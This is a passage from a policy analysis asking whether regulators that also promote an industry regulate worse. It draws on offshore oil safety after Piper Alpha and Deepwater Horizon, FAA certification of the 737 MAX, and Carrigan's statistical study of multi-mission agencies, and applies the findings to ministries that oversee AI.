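The effects of the safety case and the change of regulator cannot be separated directly, because no period combined the old regulator with safety cases. The safety case seems at first to have made all the difference, but HSE needed time to recruit and train inspectors, so the benefits of changing the regulator could have arrived late. Companies also knew from 1990 that safety cases were coming, and some started work before the law required it.

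Other things changed after the disaster too. The energy department itself ordered companies to fit emergency valves on pipelines, and the industry made many improvements of its own. The figures also aren't adjusted for the number of workers, and injuries could vary widely without any reform. Serious offshore accidents rose from 59 in 1984 to 103 in 1985, then fell back to 59 in 1987 (a separate answer in Hansard, 1991).

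HSE tried to isolate the effect of safety cases in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), which added up risk estimates from 13 installations' safety cases. Expected deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19 once the companies had made the planned improvements. However, these estimates came from the companies' own models, and three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. HSE was also judging its own system, though it acknowledged that the regulations were unlikely to be the only cause. Researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies. Managers at nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while those at ten gave more credit to Cullen's report.

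Oil and gas leaks are a better measure of the danger of another Piper Alpha, because they can lead to explosions. But HSE's records begin only in October 1992, so they don't cover the years before the move. HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases down in 2001/2* reports that major leaks fell from 13 in 1997–98 to 4 in 2001–02, although the total rose because companies reported more minor ones. OEUK's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026) lists no major leaks in 2024 or 2025.

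In *What Difference has the Cullen Report made*, Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp studied leaks from 1995 to 2011. After adjusting for the age, type and location of installations, they found that leaks fell by about 3.2% a year. When they also adjusted for the price of oil, which affects how much companies produce and spend, the estimated fall shrank to less than 1% a year and was no longer statistically significant. Their yearly estimates stay close to the 1995 level until 2004, with most of the improvement after that. A reform in 1991 could have taken that long to work, but by then many other changes could have helped reduce leaks.

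Political pressure to go easy on the industry continued under the new regulator. Charles Woolfson, a critic of the industry's safety record, described a confidential note of a meeting at which Tim Eggar, an energy minister in the 1990s, reportedly urged oil executives to leave "no stone unturned" in finding rules to remove. Woolfson also argued that companies had in effect vetoed several new regulations in talks with the regulator. Even so, another department's agency now controlled the safety rules, so Eggar had to ask the industry for help in weakening them.

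HSE also kept finding problems. Paterson reports that HSE checked about 100 installations after inspections between 2000 and 2004 raised concerns, and found that maintenance quality varied widely, even within one company. A regulator with a stake in production might have been slower to publicise these findings.

### The Minerals Management Service

Until 2010 the US Interior Department's Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased seabed to oil companies, collected their payments and inspected their rigs. That April, a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people, and millions of barrels of oil spilled into the sea.

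Within a month Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, announced that MMS had "three distinct and conflicting missions" and would be divided. A new revenue office opened that October. A year later the department gave leasing to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) and safety to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE).

The national commission that President Obama appointed to investigate the spill agreed that the old structure contributed to weak regulation. In January 2011 it concluded that MMS's built-in incentive to promote drilling, which brought in revenue, conflicted with its safety work. For years officials had considered requiring companies to have safety management plans, but industry and sceptical political appointees held the idea back. MMS also had no rule requiring the pressure test that the Deepwater Horizon crew misread shortly before the explosion.

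But the commission also blamed a shortage of expertise. MMS inspectors and engineers often lacked the training to question what companies told them about deepwater wells. A safety agency with no other duties would have had the same difficulty if Congress had given it the same staff.

Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail*, doubts that the combination of roles caused the failure, even though his statistics show that regulators with other functions tend to perform worse. His case study of MMS makes several points against the usual account:

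- MMS had largely separated its revenue collectors, based mainly in Colorado, from its offshore staff in Louisiana. The people counting the money weren't supervising the people inspecting the rigs.
- Politicians and much of the public wanted more drilling. Congress had passed a law in 1995 to encourage deepwater production, and MMS's priorities partly followed theirs.
- Some tasks that serve conflicting goals still need close coordination. Splitting them between agencies can therefore make both agencies worse at their work.

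A Cato Institute review of Carrigan's later book adds that Congress nearly abolished MMS in the 1990s, and that raising more revenue helped secure the agency's future. This complicates Carrigan's first point, because if the whole agency's survival depended on revenue, its leaders had a reason to favour drilling no matter where its revenue collectors worked.

Carrigan's point about geography is strongest against the claim that revenue collection corrupted inspection. It is weaker against the claim that leasing did, because MMS ran leasing and inspection in the same offshore programme. But his point about politics applies to any structure, because if Congress and the president want more drilling, they will press a separate safety bureau too.

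### Audits of the new bureaus, and a merger

The commission proposed an independent safety body inside Interior, with a director who would serve a fixed term and so be hard to replace for being strict. Interior instead created BSEE, whose director had no such protection and answered to the same assistant secretary as BOEM's. Salazar ordered the split eight months before the commission reported, although NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* credits it to the commission's recommendation.

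The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2016 that the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which regulates offshore drilling safety, was still using investigation and enforcement procedures from before the Deepwater Horizon spill. Its leaders had spent years occupied with reorganising. By 2021 GAO was satisfied enough with the reorganisation to remove it from its list of high-risk government work.

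BSEE strengthened its well control rules in 2016. The next year, President Trump ordered a review of them as part of a plan to expand offshore drilling, and in 2019 the bureau loosened some of them. BSEE was a separate regulator, but the multitask model would predict a result much like this when one person sets the rewards for both promotion and safety.

The Gulf has had no blowout as large since 2010, which is weak evidence that splitting MMS made drilling safer, because there was none in the agency's first 28 years either. Companies also had other reasons to be careful, including stricter rules on well design and the tens of billions of dollars BP paid for its mistakes.

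On 10 July 2026 the Interior Department reunited leasing and safety in one agency. *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the order that merged BOEM and BSEE, keeps revenue collection in a separate office to avoid conflicts of interest. It attributes the 2010 disaster mainly to companies' operational failures rather than to the structure of MMS. BP and its contractors made the fatal mistakes, but the commission had also called for changes in government policy to prevent a repeat.

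The department argues that the two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems, and that a single agency can use its staff better. Carrigan thought separation could lose coordination benefits of this sort. But the order also says the merger will help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. All the existing safety rules remain in force, but the new agency's director will decide how to divide staff between leasing, permits and inspection, so a director who wants more leases could move people away from inspecting rigs.

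That decision will be harder if the agency shrinks. E&E News' *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026) reports that the administration proposed cutting the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20%, and that senior Democrats asked GAO to investigate the merger. Meanwhile, a new law requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf over the coming decades, according to gCaptain's *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*. The director must report on the safety and inspection programme by July 2027. The department made more than 12,000 inspections in 2025, and a fall in their quality would be harder to notice than a fall in their number.

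### A word removed from aviation law

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a legal duty to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. In May 1996 a fire broke out in the cargo hold of a ValuJet airliner, which crashed in Florida and killed all 110 people on board. In 1988 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, had recommended fire detection and suppression systems for such holds, but the FAA decided that the benefits didn't justify the cost. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to require these systems among the causes of the crash.

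That October, Congress removed "promoting" from the FAA's statutory aims and made safety and security its highest priorities, but kept the words "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics". The lawmakers who negotiated the final text said they meant only to address a public perception of conflict, not to change how the FAA was organised or what it did. No staff or money moved to another agency.

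The FAA estimates that the risk of dying on a commercial flight in the United States fell by 83% in the decade after 1998. The change in the law probably contributed little. Much of the credit usually goes to better equipment and to a joint safety team, set up soon after the ValuJet crash, in which the FAA, airlines and manufacturers studied accident data and agreed on what to fix first. If that is right, close cooperation with industry improved safety.

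Cooperation could also go too far. In 2003 the FAA began a programme that treated airlines as its customers. In 2008 two of its inspectors told Congress that a supervisor had let Southwest Airlines keep flying 46 aircraft that had missed mandatory checks for cracks. The FAA had lost its promotional duty in 1996, but some of its managers still seemed to think that keeping airlines happy was part of their job.

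### How the 737 MAX was certified

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor made a flight-control system called MCAS push the plane's nose down repeatedly, and the pilots couldn't regain control.

The FAA authorises some of an aircraft manufacturer's employees to confirm, on its behalf, that new designs meet the rules. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose and supervised these employees. About 1,500 Boeing staff did this work, overseen by an FAA office of about 45 people. The transport department's inspector general found that the FAA at first handed Boeing 28 of the 87 plans for certifying the MAX, and had handed over 79 of 91 by November 2016.

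Boeing had presented MCAS as a small addition to an existing system. In 2016 its engineers made MCAS much more powerful, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn didn't know this. They agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An international panel of regulators later concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

The House transportation committee's investigation, published in September 2020, examined the role of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA under delegated authority. Several of them knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator, a delay the company classed as potentially catastrophic. The committee found no sign that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees in this role who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

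Promotion had a part in this, mostly through Congress. Lawmakers in both parties wanted American manufacturers' new aircraft approved faster, and laws in 2012 and 2018 pushed the FAA to delegate more. President Trump signed the 2018 law three weeks before the crash in Indonesia. Boeing was also racing its European rival Airbus and had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million a plane if pilots needed simulator training, so it had a strong reason to make the changes look small.

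There are also practical reasons to delegate certification. The acting head of the FAA told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification itself. Manufacturers' engineers often know a design better than any official could, and the system had helped produce some very safe aircraft. Delegation became dangerous when the FAA no longer knew enough to tell which of Boeing's decisions it needed to check.

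The FAA could have grounded the MAX after the first crash. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China, the European Union and many other countries grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

In December 2020 Congress required the FAA itself to approve the manufacturer's engineers who do certification work on the agency's behalf, and made it illegal for managers to pressure them. The FAA also took back the final inspection of each new MAX. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight, and the FAA limited how many of the jets Boeing could build. In September 2025 it let the company resume some of the final inspections.

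### Money, experts, stopping powers and investigators

The reforms separated different things, so they can't show what separation in general does. The table compares the three safety regulators after their reforms.

| | HSE, from 1991 | BSEE, 2011–26 | FAA, from 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from promotion | Different department | Different bureau, same department | Same agency, new wording |
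| Money | Government, later with fees from operators | Congress, partly from fees and rents that oil companies pay | Congress, largely from taxes on flying |
| Own experts | A specialist offshore inspectorate | Inspectors and engineers, with trouble recruiting | Many, but far fewer than Boeing in certification |
| Power to stop operations | Yes, including before a platform starts | Yes | Yes |
| Outside accident investigator | A public inquiry for Piper Alpha | The Chemical Safety Board can investigate | The NTSB |

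All three could stop dangerous operations, so that power can't explain why they performed differently. It matters who has the burden of proof. Under the safety case system, a platform stays shut until its operator convinces HSE, while FAA officials had to decide that they knew enough to ground an aircraft that was already flying. Most of the AI duties compared earlier resemble the FAA arrangement, because developers can release a model unless an official steps in.

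A regulator can still depend on the industry for money after it is separated from promotion. BSEE received part of its budget from rents on oil leases, so leasing helped to pay for inspection. This needn't make inspectors lenient, and fees can protect a regulator from budget cuts, but if leasing fell, BSEE would have to ask Congress for more money.

The lack of experts did damage in every case. The energy department sent too few inspectors to notice how badly Piper Alpha's owner managed safety, MMS staff struggled to judge deepwater wells, and the FAA didn't understand MCAS. An AI regulator that relied on developers to test their own models could end up in the FAA's position. Britain's AI Security Institute has experts but no powers.

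An outside investigator can't force a regulator to follow its advice. For example, the NTSB's advice on cargo fires was ignored. But an outside investigator can put the regulator's mistakes on record, which a ministry that both promotes and regulates an industry has little reason to do. The NTSB can also compel companies to hand over evidence, whereas Anthropic turned down the British MPs who asked for METR's full report.

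## Statistical studies of agencies with more than one mission

The public inquiries into Piper Alpha, Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima all began with an accident and worked back to the regulator. This is a sensible way to find out why a platform exploded, but it can't reliably show whether regulators should also promote an industry, because agencies that did both jobs for decades without a disaster are never the subject of an inquiry.

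Suppose a country has 100 regulators that also promote an industry and 100 that don't, and three regulators in each group have a disaster. Investigators who look only at the disasters will find three promoters and may well blame the promotion. They would have to look at the other 194 regulators to see that promotion had made no difference.

Most American regulators have more than one mission. Carrigan, who doubted the usual account of the Minerals Management Service, gathered data on 144 federal agencies and found that 38 of the 49 that regulated anything also had another kind of programme. If disasters struck these regulators at random, more than three-quarters would happen under an agency with a second mission.

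Comparing a regulator before and after it loses its promotional role can also mislead. Governments usually make this change after a scandal, which also brings new rules, more money and frightened managers. A year with a disaster is also worse than average partly by chance, so the following years would probably look better even without reform. A large sample of agencies, chosen without regard to disasters, avoids much of this bias.

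### Grades for 144 agencies

Carrigan measured performance with the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), which President George W. Bush's budget office used from 2002 to 2008. According to GAO's *Performance Budgeting* (2004), PART was meant to evaluate federal programmes consistently while officials prepared the budget. Examiners graded each programme's purpose, planning, management and results, with help from the agency that ran it. Carrigan used only the results grade, which measured how far a programme had met its goals. He matched 1,062 programmes to their agencies and averaged their grades by agency, giving more weight to programmes with more funding.

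He counted an agency as a "multiple-purpose regulator" if it had at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another type, such as grants or research. Support staff who helped the regulators didn't count as a second mission.

| Type of agency | Number | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulation and something else | 38 | 47.9 |

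The mixed agencies scored about nine points lower than all the others taken together. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time.

Carrigan then controlled for each agency's funding and its political leaning, as judged by academics, journalists and think-tank staff, and found a gap of 9.5 points. The gap was the same when he dropped political leaning and compared agencies only with others in the same government department. The gap is probably real, but the data are consistent with anything from about 2 to 17 points. Funding, politics and the mix of missions together explained only about 11% of the variation in scores, so a mixed agency could easily outperform a single-purpose one.

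The difficulty of regulating well can't explain the gap, because the agencies that only regulated had the highest average score. Combining jobs also doesn't always seem to lower scores. Carrigan tested six other types of programme, such as loans and research, and found a significantly lower score for only one, services that federal employees provide directly.

The most surprising result is that both jobs seem to have suffered about equally in mixed agencies. Their regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and their other programmes 48.2, whereas the regulatory programmes should have done worse if a second mission crowds out regulation. This doesn't fit the multitask model's prediction that officials will neglect the less rewarded task, but it isn't a direct test of that prediction, because many of the second missions had nothing to do with promoting an industry. For example, Carrigan and Poole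 count the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, as a mixed agency.

### Helping and restraining the same company

One possible reason for the low scores is that staff with several missions don't know which comes first. Carrigan tested this with government surveys from 2006 and 2008, which more than 400,000 federal employees completed. In mixed agencies, 29% of staff strongly agreed that they could see how their jobs served the agency's aims, compared with 32% elsewhere. When he allowed for this difference, the gap in scores shrank from 9.5 points to 8.2, so confusion explained about a seventh of it. When he compared agencies within the same department, confusion explained almost none of the gap.

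*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan, 2018) found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. Staff at agencies with both roles were generally less sure how their work served the agency's goals.

This is much closer to the situation of an AI ministry. India's IT ministry supplies chips to start-ups that its planned law may cover. South Korea's science ministry funds teams whose future models could cross the threshold for its strictest duties. The European Union's AI Office may have less of this conflict, because its model duties fall largely on American developers, while the Commission's promotion mission is meant to build up European industry. If Carrigan is right, whether a ministry helps the companies it regulates matters more than how many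 jobs it has.

### What the budget office's grades measured

PART scores measured how well each agency met goals it had set with the budget office, not how often accidents happened, so an agency with modest goals could score well. Carrigan thought it unlikely that examiners had set harder goals for mixed agencies, because examiners graded each programme separately and agencies had to consult outsiders about their strategic goals.

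The grades also seem to have been politically slanted. A shift in political leaning about the size of the gap between the liberal Labor Department and the more conservative Interior Department was associated with a score 11 points higher, slightly more than the effect of mixing missions. Carrigan adjusted for this, but the reviews may have differed in other ways. *Administrative Reform, Political Ideology, and Bureaucratic Effort* found that staff at liberal agencies reported putting more effort into PART, partly because their agencies ran regulatory programmes.

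A reviewer for the Cato Institute noted that the executive branch was grading its own work, and that a heavy-handed regulator might score well for efficiently destroying an industry. A lenient regulator could also score well if its goal was to process applications quickly and it did so.

Even an honest examiner would have learned little about how well agencies prevented rare disasters, because a careless regulator could easily get through PART's seven years without one and meet all its goals. The scores are therefore better evidence of how well agencies managed their programmes than of how safe they kept the public.

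It is also hard to be sure that mixing missions caused the low scores. Carrigan argues that if politicians tend to break up the worst mixed agencies, those that remain will be better than average, and the true effect will be larger than 9.5 points. That is reasonable, but politicians may also give several missions to agencies whose work would be difficult even with one. For example, an agency that manages public land has to deal with ranchers, miners and conservationists, who would all still want the same land if the agency were split in two.

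### When one agency can still be better

Carrigan distinguishes an agency's goals from the tasks that serve them. Two goals can conflict even when the people pursuing them need each other's work, so he doesn't conclude that governments should always separate missions. The United States once had one agency preparing offshore oil leases and another managing them. The two agencies neglected some work, duplicated other work and fought over jurisdiction, and the government created the Minerals Management Service partly to fix these problems.

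Congress faced a similar choice over the Federal Reserve after the 2008 financial crisis. Critics wanted it to stop supervising banks, partly because it might set monetary policy to protect struggling banks and hide its own supervisory mistakes. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, replied that the Federal Reserve's expertise made it the right supervisor for large banks. Other defenders added that supervising banks gave it useful information for monetary policy. In 2010 Congress left bank supervision with the Federal Reserve but moved consumer protection to a new bureau. Carrigan explains that the bureau was formally inside the Federal Reserve but made its own rules and had its own director, appointed by the president.

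Carrigan's *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) models the trade-off formally. A combined agency can move people and money between its goals when conditions change. But it is unsure how much politicians value each goal, so it hedges and may give each the wrong amount of attention.

For example, a new AI system might make it easier to attract investment but also easier to attack hospitals' computers. A combined ministry could move staff from investment to security the same week, while two ministries might have to wait for the next budget. This flexibility is most valuable when events make one goal easier and the other harder. But uncertainty about priorities is also most harmful then, so under the model neither arrangement is always better.

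The model assumes that the agency shares the goals of the politicians who oversee it. That is a large assumption for an AI ministry, because people who worry about internal capture worry partly that officials prefer promoting AI to making it safe. If officials do prefer promotion, they could use the same flexibility to move staff out of safety work.

A combined agency can also split its two jobs between different divisions, cities or computer systems. This makes each group's purpose clearer but makes it harder for the groups to work together. Carrigan thinks this difficulty helps explain why combined agencies scored worse even after he accounted for staff confusion. He had no measure of coordination across the 144 agencies, so this interpretation rests mainly on his case study.

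Some agencies have changed their priorities without changing their missions. *Financial Regulatory Agency Behavior* (2024) used the annual reports of three American bank regulators from the 1960s to 2006 to track how often they examined banks for consumer protection as well as financial soundness. The emphasis on consumer protection rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s, rose briefly in the 1990s and then fell again before the subprime mortgage crisis. These changes followed politics, banking crises and the agencies' own histories. All three regulators had both jobs for most of this time, so having two jobs can't by itself explain the changes.

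### Independence from politicians

Carrigan and Poole distinguish a regulator's vertical structure, which is how far politicians can control it, from its horizontal structure, which is the mix of jobs it does. Debates about AI regulators often conflate them. Four bodies from earlier in this history show that the two can occur in any combination.

| | Safety only | Safety and promotion |
|---|---|---|
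| Independent commission | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, before 2025 | US Atomic Energy Commission |
| Under a minister | Japan's nuclear safety agency, before 2012 | India's IT ministry |

Carrigan's statistics cover only the mix of jobs within each agency. He classified agencies by their own programmes, so he would have counted a safety bureau as a single-purpose regulator even if its parent department promoted the industry the bureau regulated. Japan's nuclear safety agency, which was part of the industry ministry, would have been in that group had it been American.

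There is less evidence on what independence does, though some studies have measured its effects on decisions. Carrigan and Poole cite Guidi (2011), who found that more independent competition authorities in the European Union investigated and punished more cases. Countries that take competition seriously may be more willing to grant independence, so legal independence may not have caused all of the difference.

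Appointments can change an agency's decisions quickly, even when its mission stays the same. In 1981 President Reagan appointed Michael Connolly, who was sympathetic to industry, as general counsel of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Connolly decided which cases to bring, and the agency began taking fewer to court almost immediately. The number rose just as abruptly after he left.

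Legal protection for a regulator's leaders may not mean much in practice. In developing countries, turnover among central bank heads is a better guide to a bank's independence than the law. Richer countries with independent central banks tend to have lower inflation, but inflation was often already low before the reforms that made the banks independent. As with regulators reformed after a disaster, the change in structure may get credit for something that was already happening.

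Making a regulator independent may also help to promote the industry it regulates. Carrigan and Poole cite research that found regulated companies invested more when their regulator was independent, probably because they worried less that a new government would suddenly change the rules. A government that wants data centres could therefore have a reason to give up some control over AI safety rules. However, voters have less influence over an independent regulator, and politicians may underfund it.

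### British regulators with growth objectives

The Ada Lovelace Institute studied a milder way of combining promotion and safety, in which a regulator keeps its main job but must also help the industry. In *New rules?*, Smakman and Davies (2024) compared British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions. They commissioned experts to write a case study of each, using interviews, workshops and earlier research, then looked for common themes.

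Smakman and Davies concluded that objectives to promote innovation and competitiveness can compromise safety without bringing much public benefit. Since 2021, for example, Britain's medicines regulator has had to consider whether the country is a favourable place for drug companies. Some experts said that growth objectives had led the regulator to put companies' needs ahead of patients' safety, especially when it approved drugs through faster procedures. Smakman and Davies add that about two-thirds of drugs approved through such procedures do no better than existing treatments, and that these drugs have more safety problems.

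The drug figures are weak evidence about growth objectives. Regulators may also approve drugs faster and accept more risk because very ill patients have few other options. Smakman and Davies didn't compare the regulator with a similar one that lacked the objective. In finance, the competitiveness objective was only about a year old when they wrote, so their evidence there was mostly about perceived conflicts.

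Carrigan compared many agencies using one crude score, which could show how much worse agencies with more than one mission performed but not how their officials made decisions. Smakman and Davies studied three fields chosen for their similarity to AI, and interviewed experts who could describe how pressure reaches a regulator. For instance, the medicines regulator relies mostly on industry fees, and interviewees thought pressure to approve drugs quickly might let some through without enough scrutiny. But interviewees who expect a growth objective to weaken safety may also be quick to blame it for any problems they see.

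Smakman and Davies concluded that safety suffers, while Carrigan found that regulation and other work suffered about equally. Both findings could be right, because a regulator can meet its own targets for inspections or approvals while becoming more willing to accept risks.

Smakman and Davies also found a possible drawback of narrow regulators. British finance has several specialised bodies, and some people claim that the smaller ones are easier for industry to capture. A small AI safety regulator facing a few very large developers could have the same problem.

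### Applying the results to AI ministries

The idea most likely to apply in other countries is that problems arise when one agency both helps and restrains the same companies, since this doesn't depend on anything peculiar to American government. It also suggests a practical reform short of breaking up a ministry. The ministry could keep its training courses and public data sets but hand the funding of individual developers to another body.

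Carrigan's comparison within departments is also relevant to countries that want to keep AI under one minister. Agencies with a single type of mission scored better than other agencies in the same department, even though they all answer to the same cabinet secretary. Putting promotion and safety in separate agencies may therefore help with management even if one minister oversees both, but it may do much less to make the safety agency strict if that minister wants light rules.

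The 9.5-point gap itself shouldn't be applied to India or South Korea. American agencies answer to both a president and a separate Congress, which can give them conflicting instructions. In parliamentary systems such as India's and Britain's, the government usually controls parliament, so officials may have a clearer idea of what their superiors want. But if those superiors want growth above all, fewer people can insist on safety.

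Most of the American agencies also had years to settle their goals and train their staff before anyone graded them. A new AI ministry may be confused simply because it is new. It may also gain more from keeping its few engineers together, at least until it can hire enough for two agencies.

Some AI hazards are also harder to measure. A mine safety agency can compare deaths from year to year, but an AI ministry has no similar count of dangerous abilities in models. Carrigan and Poole report that the US workplace safety agency, an experienced regulator, has traditionally spent much more time on rules about accidents than on rules about long-term illness, because accidents are easier to identify. An AI regulator with no promotional role might likewise spend most of its time on deepfakes, which are easier to see than dangerous abilities.
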